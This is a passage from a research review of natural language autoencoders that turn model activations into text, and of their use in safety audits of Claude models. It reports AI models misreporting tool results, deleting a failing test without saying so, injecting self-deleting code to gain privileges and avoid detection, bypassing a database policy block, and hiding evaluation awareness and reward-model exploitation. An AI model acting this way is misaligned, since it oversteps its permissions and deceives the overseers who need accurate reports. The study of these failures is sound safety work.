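| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The three words that most affected the reconstruction were all false. "Paint" had the largest effect even though the story had not reached the activity, so the reconstructor must have used the word as a signal for something else. This private code appeared in all five training runs.

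Dingeto checked this by training another reconstructor on descriptions that did not come from the original pair. This reconstructor had learned the words' ordinary meanings, so it should rely on "market" only if the activation was related to a market. For the parts of the story where codes had appeared, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

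The released checkpoints have shown no such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected reconstruction, and Denamganaï got a similar result when a model from outside the pair reworded them. The median rewording moved the rebuilt activation by 2.1% of the distance to one rebuilt from another conversation's description, compared with 15.2% for shuffling the words. However, 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 25%, for no reason a reader could see in the text.

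Both findings can be right. The toy verbalizer had to name an activity from a short list even when the activation contained none, so the word could carry other information. There is less reason to expect this from a verbalizer that writes open-ended text. But paraphrasing can also miss a code in which one ordinary word stands for another, which an independent reconstructor would expose.

Dingeto's flips are better evidence about the released Qwen NLA. Changing false details lowered the score only 2% of the time, and it should have done so more often if those details carried much of the information. The NLA is therefore unlikely to use a code that relies heavily on single details, although the test could have missed a code spread over several words. Training an independent reconstructor for it would be a more direct check.

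### Making the target model easier to read

A verbalizer can't reliably report something that is missing from the activation or hard to read there. Dingeto's remedy is therefore to change the target model, using a method called RECAP. While the model trains, simple linear classifiers read its activations and predict chosen facts, such as the place in the story. The training adds their error to the model's usual loss:

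total loss = next-token loss + *w* × classifier loss

The weight *w* sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep these facts readable. Dingeto then tests the activations with new probes, in case the model has adapted to the classifiers used in training.

In the toy models, the chosen facts could be recovered with new probes every time. Descriptions from a new NLA included nearly all of these facts correctly, including Mia's forest and compass, and none of the five runs produced private codes.

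The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. Fresh probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 with the method and 0.77 to 0.80 without it. When a verbalizer named a word as having appeared, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6%. The verbalizer still failed to report much of what a probe could read, so Dingeto recommends using probes to check its claims. In a test where an adversary added false words to descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high, probes caught most of the false words on the specially trained model but not on the ordinary one.

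The method made Pythia only slightly worse at predicting text, if at all. But most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the classifiers, so a developer would have to keep using them. Someone also has to choose the facts in advance, which removes much of the appeal of a tool that can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. And a fact can be readable without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

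### Informative descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Anthropic reports that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. Lek and colleagues agree, but they found that the original text didn't support most of the claims in the descriptions. They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model split each description into claims and checked them against the text. Another saw only the description, answered questions about the text, such as what its topic was, and tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

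| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

In one example, the text explained that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they indicate that the text is giving someone's real name, and two of them resemble "Grizzell". A reader could probably pick out the right continuation but would be misled about the name.

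The NLAs' descriptions also go beyond the general topic and convey some distinctions between similar texts, but far from perfectly. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that gave different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the language model had a 50% chance of choosing the right answer. With one, it gave the right answer an average probability of between 60% and 67% after the warm start and between 68% and 82% later in training (converted from the published log-probabilities).

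### Whether training increases confabulation

Confabulation stayed roughly flat in the training runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues but rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which correlated with the FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner also report a decline in accuracy. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude judge its claims about 1,000 texts. The share of claims that Claude judged plausible, meaning consistent with the text, fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training.

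The conflict may come from differences between the studies. Anthropic's result is for Claude models, while the increases are for much smaller open models. The open models' NLAs also wrote shorter descriptions, of at most 150 tokens, and different models wrote their warm-start summaries. Anthropic tracked demonstrably false claims, whereas Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but two separate teams have seen the problem get worse on small open models, so people who train NLAs for such models should expect it.

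Zhang and Turner also checked the claims of the NLA that they had warm-started on deliberately false summaries. For a text that advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and broke off at the word "wheat", Claude's summary said that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages and that the text was listing seven traditional grains. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an NLA warm-started on ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap, but the share of plausible claims from the NLA warm-started on false summaries rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

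This is strong evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from text that is almost entirely false. Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The few true parts may be enough to reconstruct the activation, since Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the ordinary NLA's 0.70. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to interpret, a kind of private code.

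Training did remove some errors. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer stopped producing it within 100 steps. A sentence that appears in every description takes up scarce space without giving the reconstructor any information. Training is less likely to remove a false detail that varies with the text, because such a detail can help the reconstructor.

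### Changing what the training rewards

Lek and colleagues also found that adding true and useful information to a description doesn't always increase the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must guess an activation of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared errors for the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the errors for the remaining two are 0 and 4, which still average 2. No other allowed guess has a lower average error, so the description doesn't increase the reward.

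Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor the description together with a copy of the activation that has random noise added. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was. Suppose the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" now rules out (0, 1), so the reconstructor can make a better estimate. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

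R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. A higher R means the description makes the real activation more probable. In the example, "horizontal" raises the reward by about log 2, the amount of information in one answer to a yes-or-no question.

| Target model | Training | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
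|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, although most of their claims were still unsupported. The reason for the reduction is less clear, because the argument about the four directions explains how the new reward can detect more information but not why it should discourage false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that they can't attribute the improvement to it alone because the runs differed in other ways.

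Bazzani and Mossing added an accuracy reward at the end of training, for which Claude scored each description from 1 to 9. Claude checked both claims about the text and predictions, comparing them with four sampled continuations. The descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

A similar reward, used throughout training, taught the verbalizer to avoid specific claims that might be wrong. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but less informative.

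Claims about the model's inner state did not affect this reward, because Claude could not check them. A verbalizer limited to 150 tokens may therefore score higher by writing about the text instead. That would make its descriptions more accurate, but also more like those of the human simulator in the SmartVault example, which reports what someone would conclude from the input.

### Claims that the input cannot settle

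A claim can be true of the model's state even if it is missing from the input. When Opus 4.6 was planning its rhyme, the prompt mentioned a carrot but no rabbit. The prompt therefore didn't support "rabbit", although the word probably described the plan correctly. A model may also infer things that a text never states. Even after removing essays that revealed the writer's first language, Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually identified that language more accurately from an NLA's descriptions than from the essays.

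A false statement about the text may still capture something true about the activation. For example, a description of a text on the Joseon dynasty might wrongly claim that the text mentions King Jungjong. If the model associated the dynasty with him, the activation could represent him anyway. For this reason, Zhang and Turner call such claims "implausible" instead of "false". Lek and colleagues left claims about hidden computation and future text out of their percentages, so their results don't show how often those claims are wrong.

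For 316 false claims with a known correct word, Dingeto applied the model's own output layer to the activation to check whether it already pointed to that word. The correct word was among the top 50 candidates only 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA read, and 10.1% near the end of the network. So the verbalizer usually wasn't missing a detail that was easy to read. But Dingeto did not test for the wrong words, so the result doesn't rule out that the activation represented one of them, such as Jungjong.

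Šekrst and Geld propose testing explanations in two steps. A researcher would first edit a clause of the explanation and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives that clause no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld would report explanations separately from the words that identify the activation, and label untested explanations as hypotheses. As a precaution, and without a measured error rate, they would also assume that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the text.

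Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to distinguish true accounts from competing false ones. This could work for claims about trademarks or Korean kings, because people can read the text and label the accounts correctly. To label accounts of a model's plans and beliefs, someone would first need to know which account was true, which is what the NLA was supposed to tell them.

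## Reading activations in safety audits of Claude

Anthropic uses NLAs when it audits new Claude models for dangerous or unexplained behaviour. An NLA's description can suggest a cause that nobody had thought of, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat these suggestions as hypotheses until other evidence supports them. The strength of each audit's findings therefore depends mostly on that evidence.

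### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. Even at tokens before "vodka", the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

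The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. A verbalizer inventing languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

The references often came before any plausible clue in the prompt, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. Someone might have translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian. Training on such pairs would teach a model to guess which language an English prompt had come from. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

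That is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, although retraining without the faulty pairs would be a more direct test. It is weaker evidence that the model believed something about the user, because a model might represent Russian only because it is about to reply in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs on a fault they call answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as its answer although its working kept producing 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers, and report that the NLAs' descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

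### A calculator that returned 492

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the output of its tools. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. They told Opus in the system prompt that the user could not see the tool's output, but that it should report results accurately. Opus answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

According to the NLA's descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that stored answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

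They checked this account with an attribution graph, the method that Lindsey and colleagues used on the Dallas prompt. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. Both this early result and the tool's 492 influenced the answer Opus wrote, but the early result had the stronger effect. The graph therefore supports the claim that Opus used a precomputed answer. It does not show whether Opus was aware of misreporting the result, so the claim that it was aware still depends on the NLA.

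### Rewards for even numbers

The experiment with the line of code that rewarded even numbers used steering as its check. Without the code, Opus always gave the odd number the user had asked for. With the code, Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions also suggested that Opus suspected an alignment test and had not yet decided between odd and even.

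When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered Opus with the resulting difference in vectors, it gave odd numbers more often. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions of the activation at the code's closing bracket and repeated this ten times with new descriptions, and every answer was a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief Opus held before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may have reacted as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the original state must have some causal connection to the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The edit also did not change the supposed suspicion of a test, so the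 experiment does not support that part of the description.

The behaviour was brittle. Changing the size of the reward in the code greatly changed how often Opus chose even numbers, and tiny numerical differences in the computation could also change its choice.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

In all three cases, the researchers could check evidence other than the NLA's output. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to verify descriptions independently works best in cases where auditors have little need for NLAs. A safety audit depends on whether a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it, and nobody can observe that belief.

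In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured awareness as follows:

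1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. Have the NLA describe the activation at each token.
3. Have a grader judge whether each description refers to an evaluation.
4. Count the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

A separate grader checked whether the model had said that it suspected a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the first grader on 97% of them. It was difficult to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task's subject or format. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness because it names SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not.

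The researchers applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For comparison, they used three kinds of real transcripts: Anthropic employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool; ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training; and conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations can look like alignment tests. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's announcement.

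| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Employees' Claude Code sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus never expressed suspicion in words. The researchers took the 4% rate for Claude Code as an approximate noise level, but it comes from only two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of awareness, while rates of 16% and 26% are harder to attribute to noise.

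Opus voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness than Opus expressed in writing. Sampling probably explains some of this gap. If 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response expressed suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss them all about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). But even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion that the model is writing down, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

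### Changing the conditions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making three changes that should strengthen or weaken the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The first was the comparison between evaluations and real use.

For the second, the researchers steered Opus with the vector from the prompt that told the model it was being tested. They added the vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The effect appeared even on sets of exam-style questions where Opus never mentioned a test. They also tested nine alignment evaluations from the original audit. Opus showed almost no awareness on six of them to begin with, and on the other three its awareness fell steadily as they subtracted more of the vector.

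Steering is the least informative of the three changes. The verbalizer probably read activations that still contained the added vector, so it may have described only what the researchers put in. That would show that an NLA can detect a representation of testing, but not that Opus has one without steering.

The third change made the prompts more realistic. Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations and left the system prompts unchanged. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

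### A belief or a reaction to artificial prompts

All three results are open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that the state may track how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. Evaluation prompts tend to look more artificial than real ones, and rewriting them makes them look somewhat less so.

This objection is stronger for capability benchmarks, because describing the task as similar to SWE-bench counts as awareness under the grading rules. Opus could recognise the format without concluding that anyone is evaluating it. People also paste benchmark questions into chatbots when they aren't running a test.

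To tell whether a state tracks a prompt's artificial appearance or a belief about being tested, researchers would need prompts where the two differ. A student who copies an exam question into a chat is a real user with an artificial-looking prompt. A natural-looking email could contain a small clue that a researcher wrote it. The state should be stronger for the exam question if it tracks appearance, and stronger for the email if it tracks a belief about being tested and the model notices the clue.

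The distinction may not matter for some purposes. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks artificial, tests will make it look safer than it is, whatever we call the state. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, gives some evidence of this effect. Anthropic reports that suppressing three vectors related to testing and monitoring moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Suppressing unrelated vectors had a smaller effect or no clear effect. The three vectors came from contrasting pairs of prompts, so the result is evidence that such states matter, but not that NLA descriptions are accurate.

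Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and warn against treating a reading of 20% as the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. The rule that a transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions qualifies is also arbitrary. If tokens were independent and transcripts alike, using 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the figure for SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 70%, and the figure for Claude Code from 4% to 15%. SWE-bench Verified would still rank higher, but neither number would mean much by itself.

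A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers object that the model could put together clues it had not connected while responding, and that a deceptive model could lie. They concede that a linear probe might also avoid both problems.

### Finding a hidden motive

The target of the auditing game is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues deliberately misaligned, so the researchers already know what is wrong with it. It exploits the errors of *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

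The target model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the target. They chose this model because it did not know about the published game. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the target's training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched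 their judgements of 22 reports.

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Agents with NLAs won 12–15% of the time, and agents without them under 3% |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | Search alone worked well, and NLAs gave no benefit |
| All training data | NLAs raised the win rate |

Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with everything. The agents tended to assume that misalignment came from later training and searched there first. When they had only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

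SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data. Here the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text, to test whether a tool could find the motive without training on the documents that reveal it.

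In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the response. The descriptions identified the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the target's odd habits to their cause, and did not help it find significantly more of them.

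The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the Oxford paper, even though its NLA training contained no mention of it. Li and colleagues had found that a verbalizer can present its own knowledge as something it read in an activation. Here, the verbalizer might recognise a recipe with chocolate and recall the paper from its own knowledge. The auditor would still learn something true about what the target had been taught, but not necessarily what the target was representing as it wrote the recipe.

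The effect of the layer is some evidence that the verbalizer's own knowledge doesn't fully explain the result. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but never reward models. If the verbalizer's own knowledge were enough, these NLAs should have mentioned reward models too. A more direct check would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned the biases.

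The result also shows how easily an audit could miss a motive. Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through a model, and the researchers knew to look at an earlier one only because of previous work on this same model. Even with the right layer, more than 80% of the investigations without training data failed.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic listed "activation oracles" among the tools for its audit of Opus 4.6. These were early NLA verbalizers, and Anthropic renamed them in the Mythos Preview card to avoid confusion with the question-answering oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. In the same card, Anthropic warns that they can confabulate details, but it regards a concept as solidly supported if it appears consistently, especially across several tokens.

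Anthropic translated Mythos Preview's activations into plain language at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It found awareness of being evaluated, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs of awareness in another 9.4%. In real Claude Code sessions, it found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

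Results from a probe for evaluation awareness matched these results only weakly. Anthropic describes the probe as noisy and illustrates unspoken awareness with four examples that both methods flagged. In one, a simulated bank customer hinted at suicide and the model gently offered crisis resources. The descriptions referred to the exchange as a safety test, although the model treated the user as a real person in distress in its reasoning.

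The card also uses descriptions to explain misconduct. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer described this as a "cleanup to avoid detection", while SAE features for strategic manipulation were also active. The agreement between the two methods makes the comment's innocent explanation less likely.

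The two methods did not always agree. In another task, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, with phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". SAE features indicated that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but none concerned a grader.

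Anthropic trusted the descriptions anyway because they were so persistent, and suspected that its SAEs were too limited to have learned the relevant feature. That could be right, but a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake across tokens. The system prompt had also said that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer could have picked up the idea of grading from that text. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

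### Opus 4.8 and later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 extends the search for hidden thoughts about graders to tens of thousands of training episodes. As in the earlier study, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each episode. In about 5% of episodes, they found signs that the model was reasoning about a grader although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those with prompts that mentioned grading, the model seemed to be trying to exploit the grader.

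Anthropic calls these findings preliminary and does not trust them as precise estimates. The true rate could be higher because the researchers read so few tokens, and the average over training may not represent the finished model. The rate could also be lower, because some flags may be false positives. Anthropic does not report how often these occur, and each episode has 50 chances to produce one. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a grader, and errors were independent, about 5% of episodes would be flagged by mistake.

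An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also points out that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The second point applies strongly to NLAs because Claude wrote the summaries that Anthropic's verbalizers first learned to imitate, the verbalizers are themselves versions of Claude, and another Claude judges their descriptions.

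Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, again reports significant awareness of evaluation and grading that the model does not always express. For these models and for Opus 5, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based investigator. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the investigator looked for internal states that conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. The themes included hidden thoughts about graders and awareness of destructive actions and of inventing facts.

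The investigator read transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, so its findings can't be used to estimate how common these states are in the released model. In one transcript, Opus 5 noticed that two rules would charge the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final output left out the note. The NLA's text at the point of the decision included "the grader likely won't care". The omission is visible from comparing the plan with the output, but only the NLA's text suggests a motive.

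In another transcript, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a production database, and the model used a workaround without asking. The NLA's text just before the workaround indicated that the user had approved, although no approval appears in the transcript. Anthropic suggests that the model believed it had permission, but NLAs often make false claims about the text, and this could be one. Steering against the supposed approval and checking whether Opus 5 then stopped to ask would help distinguish a false belief in the model from a confabulation by the verbalizer.

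Bazzani and Mossing built audit-style tests in which researchers know more of the answer. In one, Qwen3-8B reads 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then a final question with the mark beside a wrong one. If Qwen answers incorrectly, the researchers remove the mark and ask again to find out whether it caused the mistake. A judge then tries to work this out from the NLA's description alone. Training beyond the first 100 steps did not improve the results, and neither did changes to the NLA that helped on most other tests. The researchers think the activation may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the mark.

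## Reading mathematics that a model does without writing it down

In another test, a model has to answer mathematics problems at once, without writing out intermediate steps, so any steps it takes exist only in its activations. Researchers can read the problem, work out a correct method and see the model's answer, but they don't know how the model reached that answer. A description of the activations should tell them. Even a description that gives a correct method could be wrong, because the model may have used a different method or remembered the answer.

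Hu and Greenblatt (2026) ran this test on the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found some hints of reasoning but very few coherent accounts of it.

### Nine hundred competition problems

About 600 of the problems came from American middle-school competitions and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. The prompt included ten solved examples and stated each problem five times, which made the models slightly more accurate. The NLA then described a single activation, at the last token before the answer. Most of the relevant computation seems to happen at that token, since the answers changed little when the researchers blocked its access to most of the computation at the tokens between the problem and it.

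Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on several questions, including:

- **Output:** Could a reader tell from it what the model answered?
- **Method:** Does it name or describe the approach that the model took?
- **Values:** Does it contain the results of the steps along the way?
- **Coherence:** Do its steps form a line of thought that ends in the model's answer?
- **Mistake:** If the answer was wrong, does it identify the error that caused it?

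The graders nearly always agreed about the output but often disagreed about values and mistakes, so the results for those two are rough.

Gemma answered only 15% of all the problems correctly, and Llama 18%. When a problem is far too hard, a model may just guess, leaving no reasoning for the NLA to describe. The table therefore covers the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right and 78 wrong. The Qwen NLA's descriptions were close to useless.

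| The description... | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| makes clear which answer the model will give | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| at least hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

A description that mentions the answer means little by itself, because the descriptions often end with a long list of candidate numbers. For wrong answers, 6% of Gemma's descriptions and 3% of Llama's hinted at a possible mistake, but none made the graders reasonably confident that the mistake explained the answer. The descriptions were least informative when the model was wrong, which is when an auditor would most want an explanation.

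The NLAs may not be the only cause of the poor results. They read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Gemma may not have computed its answer by then. Linear probes predicted the first digit of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". The researchers trained these probes on little data, so this is only tentative evidence.

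### The slope of a line

One of the best descriptions was for a problem that asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The slope is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance:

(9 − (−5)) / (6 − (−1)) = 14/7 = 2

Gemma answered 2. The description gave the formula "(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)", the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some wrong candidates such as 1.5. The formula and both values also appeared when the researchers changed the solved examples and stated the problem only once, so they were probably not specific to one prompt.

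The value 14/7 is the most interesting part. Anyone who knows the problem is about slope could supply the formula, but 14 and 7 depend on the coordinates, which the description doesn't mention. Either Gemma's activation represented these numbers, or the verbalizer recovered the coordinates and did the subtraction itself.

### A mistake about pseudoprimes

In another problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive integer *n* for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, which gives 65 = 5 × 13 and 63 = 7 × 9, but Gemma answered 561.

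The number 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, which makes the error less strange than it looks. Carmichael numbers are a kind of *pseudoprime*, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers and included the words "The smallest composite number which is a pseudoprime is...". It didn't include 561 itself, but it suggested how Gemma might have arrived at it.

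Hu and Greenblatt edited the description to be about the smallest power of two with composite neighbours. They then steered Gemma with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had done with the rabbit and the mouse, and Gemma's answer changed to 6.

Vectors made in the same way for other problems also corrected Gemma's answer to this one 17% of the time, so this result doesn't clearly confirm the description. The researchers tried the method on 65 problems where the description contained something that looked like a mistake. A problem's own vector corrected the answer in 11 cases, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected it in 10. The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a general signal that Gemma has made a mistake. It seems that almost any vector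 could sometimes move Gemma off a wrong answer.

One success is therefore weak evidence that a description is right. If the method works 50% of the time when the description is right and 17% of the time when it is wrong, a single success only roughly triples the odds that the description is right.

The mistake was also easy to guess. Opus 4.7 identified it from the problem and Gemma's answer, without seeing the description. When the researchers gave Gemma the same information and had it make up descriptions, three out of ten mentioned Carmichael numbers.

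Across all the problems Gemma got wrong, only one other description identified a mistake that plausibly explained the answer, and steering against that mistake did not produce the right answer. On Llama's ten best candidates, steering sometimes changed the answer but never corrected it.

### Inventing the steps in between

The verbalizer might be working out roughly what the problem was and what the target model will answer, then making up steps that connect them. This is a form of input inversion, with a guess at the output added. The steps would often be right, because there are only a few sensible ways to solve an easy problem, but they would not be evidence of how the target model solved it.

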